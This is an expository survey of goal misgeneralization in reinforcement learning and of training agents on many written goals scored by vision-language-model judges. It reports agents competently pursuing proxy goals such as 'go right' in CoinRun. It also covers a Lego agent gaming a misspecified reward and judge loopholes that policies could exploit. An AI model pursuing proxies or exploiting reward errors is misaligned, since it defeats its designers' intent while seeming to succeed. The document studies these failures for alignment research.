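# Training on many language-specified goals as a remedy for proxy goals

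## How an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make behaviour that brought high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps the agent's observations to actions.

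Designers write the reward function to express what they want done, but the policy learns whatever behaviour scored well in the situations that came up during training, not the reward function itself. If those situations all share some accidental regularity, a policy can score perfectly by relying on it, and then skilfully continue to rely on it after it has stopped holding. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. One proposed remedy is to train a single agent on thousands of goals written in ordinary language, in the hope that only an agent that follows the written goal can succeed at all of them.

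### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. Software generates each level from a random seed, so training levels never run out.

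Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the right-hand wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, with 10 for the coin and 0 for anything else, but on every training level getting the coin and going right required the same movements.

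"Go right" is here a proxy goal, which a policy pursues because it coincided with reward in training, though the designers did not intend it. The agent could rely on this goal because the scene contained a cue, a feature such as the layout or camera angle that predicts the task in training but does not define it. In CoinRun, the cue was the right-hand end of the level, which predicted the location of the coin that defined the reward.

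The agent could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall", because both fit the training levels equally well. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Their training method also produces a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall, whether or not a coin was in view. So the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

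It is a little less clear how thoroughly the agents ignore the coin, but they are at most weakly drawn to it. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that cannot see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it somewhat less often than that. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent's reward was nearly the same when they made the coin invisible. In another replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, ran their agent on 50,000 test levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a script that only cycles through three rightward moves, got the coin in 55.50%. They think skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference. They scored the agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

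### Neither a bad reward nor a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent, in conditions unlike those of training, gets low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. The agent competently pursues a proxy goal even though its training reward was correct. The competence and the correct reward each distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure.

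The more familiar failure is a wrongly specified reward. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent whose designers wanted it to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. If the score is high, as it is for the Lego agent, the reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent's score is low, so its failure is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as correct but underspecified, meaning that it is consistent with more than one goal.

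An agent that fails through incompetence behaves differently from one that has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert partner who knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. Only the second case is goal misgeneralization, and its outcome is worse because the penalties add up, whereas an agent that flounders ends up with a reward of about zero.

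Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of competence. It measures whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent is maximizing some reward or if it is a "device", meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions. In a small grid world, they generated one set of paths that led reliably to where the goal used to be, and another that wandered at random except along one memorized route. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent rather than a device produced the first set, and 0.0674 for the second. The calculation quickly becomes intractable outside toy worlds, so in practice researchers judge competence by watching what the agent does. Neither method requires the network to represent a goal internally, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition, which concerns behaviour, doesn't either.

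### Two functions that fit the same data

Shah and colleagues explain the failure in general terms. Training searches a family of functions $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, for one that scores well on the training data. Suppose two functions, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, both score well in training but behave differently in some later situation. In CoinRun, $f_{\theta_1}$ heads for the coin and $f_{\theta_2}$ heads right. Which one training finds then depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on the inductive biases of the model and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to arrive at some functions more readily than others.

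Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. One of their experiments shows an inductive bias without any positional cue. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was consistent with either.

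An agent can learn a proxy goal even when its training data contain some evidence against the proxy. In Shah and colleagues' "Monster Gridworld", an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were therefore useful. It got points for eating apples but never for picking up shields. Yet in 200-step episodes, where the monsters often all died early, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had therefore experienced worlds without monsters, did not do this.

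### How much variety it takes

When two functions agree on all the training data, the obvious fix is to add data on which they disagree. Langosco and colleagues tried this by placing the coin at random in a fraction of the training levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing more reduced it further. The 100,000 original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but this didn't prevent the failure because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

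In another variation, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within only the last 20% of the level's length, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. Small displacements seem to have been enough, provided that they happened often.

Other environments require more training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, or greater variation among them. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the CoinRun experiments never tested a nonzero share of distinguishing levels below 2%. In three small maze games, they tested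 shares from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, two of the games showed goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

They also prove a theorem that explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are informative, meaning that the two goals call for different behaviour, and scale the reward so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the levels where the goals agree and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average reward is within $\alpha$ of the best policy's. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, but stops at a policy whose average reward is within some $\varepsilon$ of it. Whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the policy that pursues only the proxy is one of those at which training may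 stop. If 2% of levels are informative, ignoring the coin lowers the average reward by at most 0.02, and by rather less in practice because the agent sometimes runs into the coin by accident. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. It leaves out inductive biases, so it can't be used to predict whether training will end up there, and in CoinRun, making 2% of levels informative helped a lot.

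In all these experiments, the experimenters had the advantage of knowing which proxy to separate from the goal. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data as a general measure against goal misgeneralization, but they say the main difficulty is that someone has to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. People fail at this even in image classification. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

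Features that never vary during training, and that nobody thinks of as features, are harder still. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurant tables during it. They also report a real, much smaller example with the language model Gopher. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with exactly two unknown quantities for it to ask about. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The model had learned to ask at least one question before answering, which fit all ten examples.

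### The proposal: many goals in words

The CoinRun agent sees only the screen, so its goal can only come from regularities in what it sees and what gets rewarded. An ordinary policy like this one, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ given the scene $s$. An instruction-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, also takes as input a goal $g$ written in words, so designers can change the goal between episodes without changing the game. In a modified CoinRun, $g$ might be "collect the coin" in one episode, and "stand on the crate nearest the start" or "reach the far wall without touching the coin" in others.

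The case for training on a great many such goals comes down to four premises.

1. Pretrained judges make rewards for thousands of written tasks cheap. A judge is a model, already trained on large amounts of text and images, that scores whether the agent has achieved a written goal, so nobody has to program a separate reward for each one.
2. With enough tasks, no single cue predicts reward. Running right earns the reward under some instructions and forfeits it under others.
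3. A policy that earns high reward must therefore use the instruction.
4. A policy that uses the instruction has the intended goal.

If the argument works, it would avoid the difficulty that Shah and colleagues raise. Designers would no longer have to guess which proxy an agent might learn and build levels where it fails. With so many tasks, most proxies would fail somewhere even if nobody had thought of them, and the instruction would be the only input that stayed informative across all the tasks.

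In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes putting human instructions in the virtual worlds where agents learn, with a large reward for obeying them and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions would frequently conflict with the agents' existing motivations, to weaken the correlation between reward and any behaviour other than doing what the human asked. This is close to the argument's second and third premises, but Ngo's agents develop general intelligence by competing and cooperating with one another, and the proposal doesn't include a pretrained judge. Ngo accepts that the plan relies heavily on obedience carrying over from simulated tasks to real ones.

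Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay supports something like the fourth premise. It is about language agents, which plan with a large language model and store their goals as written sentences. An agent trained by reward on yellow diagonal lines cannot tell whether colour or shape matters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a written sentence can tell a language agent which one matters, even if the two have been perfectly correlated in everything the agent has encountered. But the language agents they describe get their goal from a text file that the surrounding program feeds to the model, without any reward training on that goal. The four-premise argument requires that a written goal also settle which feature matters for a policy trained by reward, where that goal is one input among several.

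## Rewards for thousands of written tasks from pretrained models

The first premise of the argument is that programming a separate reward for each written goal takes a lot of work. In CoinRun, the reward needs almost no programming because the game already registers when the character touches the coin. But Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) note in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that success at a goal like "build a house" is hard to express in code even in a simulator, where the program has access to every variable. In the physical world, the reward has to come from observations such as camera images. An agent with a thousand written goals would need a thousand reward programs, and a single pretrained model that judges success would replace them all.

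### Turning CLIP into a judge

Baumli and colleagues built their judge from CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its text encoder $\psi$ does the same for a sentence. Training on captioned images pushed the embeddings of a picture and its caption to point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings therefore measures how well a sentence fits a picture.

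The reward takes four steps.

1. After each action, the image encoder embeds the new screen image $o$.
2. The text encoder embeds the agent's goal $g$ and a number of other goals from the same environment. Together these goals form the set $G$.
3. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the probability of its own goal exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and 0 otherwise.

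In symbols,

$$p(o,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(o),\psi(g))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{g'\in G}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(o),\psi(g'))/\tau\big)},\qquad r(o,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(o,g)>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies small differences between cosines. Baumli and colleagues drew the other goals at random and kept them fixed throughout training. Otherwise, the same image could have received a reward at one point in training but not at another.

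Suppose, for example, that the agent is holding up a mug, and the image has a cosine of 0.30 with "lift the mug", 0.27 with "lift the plate", 0.25 with "lift the book" and 0.22 with "lift the toy car". With $\tau = 0.01$, the probability of "lift the mug" is about 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.9 the agent gets its reward. If the instruction had been "lift the plate", the same image would have given a probability of about 0.05 and no reward.

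Baumli and colleagues trained a policy from random starting values on this reward alone in two environments, and used the simulator's true reward only to check the results. In Playhouse, a simulated home in first-person view, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or pick it up and place it near another one. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, it had to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one of a set that also included fifty less well-known ones. The researchers describe the result as a single agent that can solve thousands of written goals.

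As the judged reward rose during training, the true reward on goals held out of training also rose. The two rewards differed systematically because CLIP makes mistakes. Baumli and colleagues report that, within the amount of training they did, the true reward did not fall while the judged reward continued to rise. They also left open a loophole in which a policy might earn rewards by visiting every object, since an episode ends successfully at the first image that passes the threshold.

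As the judges grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, both precision (the share of rewarded images that showed real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that earned a reward) improved on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. Agents trained with the larger judges also got more true reward on held-out goals. On the phone, the wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe how things look rather than what to do.

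Also in 2023, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues used CLIP more simply in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image of a simulated humanoid robot and of one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling and doing the splits, with a 100% success rate as rated by one author. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time, but never succeeded in crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Only the largest publicly available CLIP model was good enough to teach the poses featured in the paper.

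These experiments show that a sentence can replace a reward program, but they can't show that a policy will follow written instructions. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a separate policy for each pose and gave the sentence describing the pose only to the reward model. Each policy had a single pose to learn, such as kneeling, so it didn't need an instruction.

Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, gave the sentence to the policy. They wrote 256 tasks for a humanoid with a box, split them in half, and trained one agent on each half. They tested each agent on the other half against a design that first searches for a pose whose image matches the sentence, then uses a pose-reaching policy to get there. That design scored higher than the agents on 205 of the 256 tasks. Cachet and colleagues suspect that 128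 sentences are too narrow a training set, whereas poses are easy to generate by the million. They also found that the judge's score changes erratically as the body moves, which makes it hard to learn from.

### Models that both set the tasks and score them

Newer systems use general-purpose models to judge attempts, and some also use a model to write the tasks. Google DeepMind's report *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. In its self-improvement experiments, one copy of Gemini proposes tasks that look achievable from the agent's current position. Another copy scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The rubric also lowers the score for unnecessary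 actions, which should reduce the reward for wandering from object to object.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. On a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent initially reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it reached 50 on every task, and its average exceeded that of experienced human players. Gemini scored both the training attempts and this test, so the test would not reveal a mistake that Gemini makes consistently. The agent's progress through the game is more independent evidence. After training on tasks that Gemini set, and while following a person's instructions, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. The team also trained the agent in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive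 worlds, and the agent's scores rose on most of the held-out tasks in natural landscapes.

SIMA 2 learned its basic skills first from recordings of human players, and then from reinforcement learning on tasks with a programmed check of success. People suggested most of those tasks. The Gemini judge was added only later, to extend the agent to worlds without such checks.

The largest task counts come from the web. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten existing collections and expanded them with the language model GPT-4o, producing 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of facts that a successful attempt must satisfy. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner. Its rubric has nine facts in three groups, covering the concert's eligibility, the pianist and the event details. GPT-4o then made five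 easier tasks from subsets of those groups. An attempt earns a reward only if GPT-4o finds every fact satisfied, but a reference answer overrides GPT-4o's judgment if the original collection includes one.

Bai and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against human ratings of 80 attempts. The rubrics made it more accurate and more precise, but also made it reject more of the successful attempts. They accept this because missing a success only slows learning, while rewarding a failure teaches the model the wrong thing. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites not used in the training. GPT-5, without this training, scored 29.8% on a sample of the same test.

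The total of nearly 300,000 tasks is a little misleading as a measure of variety. About half of the tasks are on 20 websites, and the other sites average little more than one task each. So on most of these sites, the agent rarely sees the same starting page with two different instructions.

Judges for web and computer tasks are useful but noisy. *Weblica* (2026), another training environment for web agents, also uses GPT-4o as a judge and reports 88% agreement with human evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats judge errors as noise with a known structure. Its judge receives the instruction and the final screenshot and returns yes or no. Training on the raw verdicts improved the agents, and correcting for the noise added 5.1 percentage points, for a total gain of 12.6 points across three benchmarks.

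Noise of this kind has a standard correction. Suppose the judge passes a real success with probability $b$ and a failure with probability $a$. An attempt whose true reward is $r$, either 0 or 1, then gets an average verdict of $a+(b-a)r$. The correction replaces each verdict $j$ with $(j-a)/(b-a)$, which equals the true reward on average. It is undefined if the judge passes failures as often as successes, because $b-a$ is then zero.

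*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that the final state alone is not enough to determine whether an agent completed its task, and that the whole record may run to hundreds of screenshots. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, avoid model judges. A language model builds a working copy of a real website, and a program can inspect the copy's internal state. The agent generates its own tasks there, each with a programmed check. These rewards take little human work because the models do the programming, but the method only works for tasks whose success shows up in the copy's internal state.

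Many office tasks don't have such a check. *Agent-R²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on 1,000 synthesized tasks to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to produce files for realistic office work. A larger model scores the finished files against a written rubric for each task. So the first premise holds on cost. Whether the rewards are accurate enough for the rest of the argument depends on what kind of mistakes the judge models make.

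### Different scores for the same outcome

The argument fails if the judge mistakenly scores outcomes the same way under different instructions, even if this mistake is rare overall, because the reward then cannot teach the policy to tell those instructions apart. Suppose a robot must put a mug to the left of a plate in half of its episodes and to the right in the other half, and the judge passes either arrangement under either instruction. A policy that always puts the mug on the left then earns as much reward as one that follows the instructions. Ten thousand more tasks with the same flaw would not help, because their rewards would not depend on which instruction was given either.

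A judge that only partly distinguishes the two arrangements gives a proportionally weaker incentive. If it passes the correct arrangement with probability $b$ and the wrong one with probability $a$, an obedient policy earns $b$ on average, and one that always goes left earns $(a+b)/2$. The obedient policy's advantage is therefore $(b-a)/2$. If left-or-right tasks make up a share $\alpha$ of training, obedience adds only $\alpha(b-a)/2$ to the average reward. With a share of 2%, that is 0.01 for a perfect judge and 0.001 for a judge that passes 60% of correct arrangements and 50% of wrong ones. The smaller this incentive is, the more easily training can stop at a policy that ignores the difference between the two arrangements, as with the rare informative levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem.

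A policy built on a pretrained language model may already distinguish left from right, even though the reward doesn't reinforce the distinction. But a policy that starts from random weights, like the one Baumli and colleagues trained, has to learn the distinction from the reward, either on these tasks or on related ones that the judge scores more accurately.

The CLIP judge's results also depend on its comparison set. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.300 with "the mug is left of the plate", 0.299 with "the mug is right of the plate", and 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 with three unrelated goals. If the judge compares each sentence only with the unrelated goals, the two sentences get probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.94, and both pass a threshold of 0.9. If the comparison set contains both sentences, they get about 0.51 and 0.46, and neither passes. The agent then gets no reward for either arrangement,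 but it also isn't taught anything false.

Early judges were weak on spatial relations. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute their failures to known limits of the models, including poor spatial reasoning. Cachet and colleagues found that a judge with only a front view gave a high score for "holding a blue box" to a humanoid standing well away from the box, because the two looked close together from that angle. Averaging the scores from three views helped, but the models still weren't good at judging relationships between objects, so Cachet and colleagues put off tasks with many objects until better models arrived.

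*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well newer, better models judge robots. Its benchmark has 2,831 videos of real robots from 14 types of hardware, each with an instruction and a human-verified progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers tested 22 vision-language models, including two of their own. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for reasoning about robots, by 0.91. Errors also varied widely between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one laboratory's data and 1.37 on another's.

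Some of these errors occur because the judge is too quick to score a robot as having followed the instruction. *D&A* (2026) reports that vision-language models often report progress in failed attempts, partly because existing methods assume success or score each moment only relative to others in the same video. A judge with this bias will give the same video high scores under several incompatible instructions. The proposed remedy, which needs no training, is to have the model first write out what complete success would look like and then score the video against that description. With this change, ordinary models matched or beat specially trained judges.

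An experiment in *Large Reward Models* (2026) shows that an unreliable judge can harm a robot's learning. The researchers used a judge's progress scores to weight the examples a robot learned from. They compared Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, with a judge they had trained for the purpose. The table gives the robot's success rate over 60 trials per task.

| Task | No judge | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
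|---|---|---|---|
| Put giraffe in bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Put can on cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Take tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The untrained judge taught the tissue task better than the other judge did, but it made the robot much worse at opening a drawer. Someone who adds thousands of tasks without checking each one would not know which tasks the judge was making the robot worse at.

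### Training judges on mismatched instructions

Training a model specifically to give rewards requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot also shows it failing to "clean the pot on the stove" and only partly succeeding at putting the pepper on a shelf. A vision-language model describes the video, a language model proposes other instructions with lower scores, and a final check discards doubtful cases. They also cut successful videos short to produce examples of partial progress.

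To see what these examples contributed, they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on different mixtures of data. With everything included, its average error on the benchmark was 0.845. Without the changed instructions and shortened videos, the error was 1.450, worse than the same model's 1.032 before this training. With those examples removed, every video from the demonstration datasets carried the top score, so the judge probably picked up a cue, as a policy can, and learned to give such videos a 5 whatever the instruction said.

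With the changed instructions but no shortened videos, the error was 1.075, about the same as before training, so both kinds of example were needed to improve on the original model. On the part of the benchmark made up of natural successes and failures from one robot platform, the error was about 0.8 with or without these examples. The judge had already seen natural failures from that platform in training. The large gain was on the rest of the benchmark, where Lee and colleagues made the failures by the same methods as the training examples, so the result probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

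The 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest error of all 22 models, at 0.665, and its rewards worked for training a real robot arm. On a task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 5% to 50% with this model's rewards, to 10% with those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and to 75% with those from a human. On a task of opening a drawer, the rate rose from 10% to 80% with this model, 45% with Gemini, and 90% with a human. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The experiment shows that the model can recognize success, but because the robot practised one task at a time, it doesn't show that the model's rewards would make a policy attend to the instruction.

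Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, applied the same idea to computer screens. For each recording of a successful task, they had GPT-5.2 write a different instruction that would be plausible on the same screen but that the recording doesn't fulfil, and name the step at which the mismatch becomes clear. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained partly on these pairs of recordings and mismatched instructions judged 84.7% of recordings correctly, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2.

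A model can help train a judge better than itself because writing a false instruction is easier than spotting one. If a recording is correctly labeled "put the mug left of the plate", a language model can produce a false instruction by changing "left" to "right", without seeing the recording. The method can therefore teach a judge distinctions that no existing judge makes reliably, provided that the original labels are correct and a person or model comes up with the contrasting instruction. The filtering step can remove some of this benefit. Lee and colleagues use a vision-language model to reject training examples that it classifies as wrong, and a model that confuses left with right may reject the examples that would have taught the difference.

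## When a policy has to read its instruction

A policy can earn high reward without using its instruction, even with enough tasks that no single cue predicts reward. This is a gap in the argument for training on written goals, which relies on the lack of such a cue to show that the policy must use its instruction. Suppose a robot trains on a thousand tasks, each in a different kitchen, so that it washes a pan in one and waters a plant in another. No single feature predicts reward across all the kitchens, but each kitchen as a whole predicts its own task perfectly. An instruction-blind policy, which acts on the scene alone, could learn what to do in each kitchen and earn the reward every time.

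Whether a policy has to read therefore depends on how much more reward it can earn with the instruction than without it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) calls an observation "material" if the highest reward a policy can earn falls when the policy no longer receives it. If the instruction is material, every optimal policy uses it, since a policy that ignores it can't do better than the best policy that never receives it. In the thousand kitchens, the instruction is immaterial, because a policy can earn just as much reward without it.

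### How much the scene leaves open

Information theory gives a way to measure how far a scene settles the task. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the instruction $l$ takes its possible values with probabilities $p(l)$, its entropy is

$$H(l) = -\sum_l p(l)\log_2 p(l).$$

The entropy of $n$ equally likely instructions is $\log_2 n$ bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the instruction. For a thousand of them, it is about 10 bits. The conditional entropy $H(l\mid v)$ is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene $v$.

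Conditional mutual information measures how much the action $a$ depends on the instruction once the scene is known. It compares two observers who try to predict the action, one who sees only the scene and one who sees the instruction as well:

$$I(l;a\mid v) = H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,l).$$

For a blind policy this is zero, because the instruction doesn't help anyone predict what the policy will do.

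The bound takes two steps. The joint uncertainty about action and instruction is the same whichever of them an observer learns first, so

$$H(a\mid v) + H(l\mid v,a) = H(l\mid v) + H(a\mid v,l).$$

Rearranging this gives a second expression for the mutual information. Since $H(l\mid v,a)$ can't be negative,

$$I(l;a\mid v) = H(l\mid v) - H(l\mid v,a) \le H(l\mid v).$$

*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) both use this bound to explain why robots trained on demonstrations ignore instructions. If the scene determines the instruction, then $H(l\mid v)=0$, and the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene provides. For any policy that reads the instruction, there is then one that ignores it and behaves identically throughout training, so training reward can't distinguish the two.

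### What a blind policy can earn

Bits are not rewards, so the next step is to work out what a blind policy earns. Suppose that a success earns 1, and that the tasks in each scene are mutually exclusive, meaning that no single course of action achieves more than one of them. A blind policy must settle on one task per scene, and it succeeds whenever that happens to be the task in the instruction. It does best by choosing the likeliest one, which gives an average reward of

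$$R_{\text{blind}} = \sum_v p(v)\,\max_l\, p(l\mid v).$$

If every combination of scene and task is equally common, this is the number of scenes divided by the number of combinations. The table compares four training sets. A policy that reads its instruction always scores 1 on each of them.

| Training set | $H(l)$ | $H(l\mid v)$ | Blind policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenes with one task each | 10 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
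| 100 scenes with ten different tasks each | 10 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.1 |
| 100 scenes with the same ten tasks in each | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.1 |
| Two blocks, with a lamp beside the right one in 98% of episodes | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.98 |

The first two training sets each contain a thousand tasks, but only the second rewards a policy for reading its instruction. The third contains only ten different instructions, yet it penalizes a policy that ignores them as heavily as the second does. The prediction of 0.1 is realistic, since Lian and colleagues measured a success rate of 9.8% for a robot policy trained without instructions on LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark that sets several tasks in the same scene.

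The same calculation gives a rough figure for WebGym, which has 292,092 web tasks on 127,645 sites. If every task were equally common and the tasks on each site were mutually exclusive, a blind policy that had memorized one task per site could earn about 0.44. The true ceiling is probably higher, because many of WebGym's easier tasks are parts of harder ones, so completing a harder task may also satisfy an easier one. A real agent would struggle to memorize that many sites, and WebGym's agent starts from a language model that can already read. Still, the ceiling for a blind policy is far higher on WebGym's nearly 300,000 tasks than on ten tasks in one room.

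A cue in the scene can make reading the instruction almost useless, even when every scene has two possible tasks. Suppose a robot faces a red block and a blue block, the instruction names one of them at random, and the episode ends when the robot touches either. A lamp stands beside the named block in a share $p$ of episodes and beside the other block in the rest. A policy that goes to the block beside the lamp has a success rate of $p$, while one that reads and follows the instruction has a success rate of 1. Reading therefore raises the success rate by 0.5 when $p=0.5$, where the lamp gives no information, but by only 0.02 when $p=0.98$.

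This is the same margin as in CoinRun with the coin moved in 2% of levels, and by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, training may likewise stop at a policy that follows the lamp. Adding unrelated tasks makes the problem worse by shrinking the margin. If the block task makes up one episode in a hundred, following the lamp instead of the instruction lowers the average reward by only 0.0002.

A policy that goes to whichever block a lamp marks can easily be mistaken for one that reads its instruction. If someone places the lamp according to the instruction, changing the instruction moves the lamp, and the policy goes to the newly named block. To tell the two policies apart, one has to change the instruction and leave the lamp where it is. Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal decision can respond to something the agent never observes. In their example, a model predicts university grades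 from an applicant's high school. Race influences which school the applicant attended, so the prediction can respond to race even though the model doesn't receive it as an input.

### Small losses and large failures

Many robot policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without any reward. Training then minimizes a loss that measures how poorly the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, and at its best this loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the action. Xu and colleagues turn the information bound into a statement about this loss. If $H(l\mid v)\le\varepsilon$, then

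$$L_{\text{reader}} \le L_{\text{blind}} \le L_{\text{reader}} + \varepsilon,$$

where each $L$ is the lowest loss that a policy of that kind can reach. They expect $\varepsilon$ to be small in most robot datasets because a recording contains many images but only one instruction, and most of the images nearly determine it. If a drawer is visible, for instance, the instruction is very probably to open or close it. (That alone could still leave one bit, unless the drawer's position shows which of the two is possible.)

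A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in success. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam et al., 2019) describes a T-shaped maze where the agent starts at the bottom and the goal lies at one end of the crossbar. The goal affects the agent's choice only at the junction, which the paper calls a "decision state". Suppose the walk takes 20 steps and the two ends are equally likely. A policy that imitates an expert needs no instruction on the way up, and after the turn it can see which way it is going. The instruction contributes one bit at one step, an average of 0.05 bits per step, but without it the policy reaches the wrong end half the time.

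To judge whether earning reward requires reading the instruction, $v$ should stand for the scene at the start of the episode and $a$ for everything the policy then does. Averaging over individual images and movements gives too little weight to the few moments that decide the outcome.

Goyal and colleagues also show that depending more on the goal isn't always better. They trained agents with a penalty on the mutual information between goal and action, so that the agents would use the goal only where it brought more reward. After training in two-room mazes, these agents solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while agents trained without the penalty solved fewer than half.

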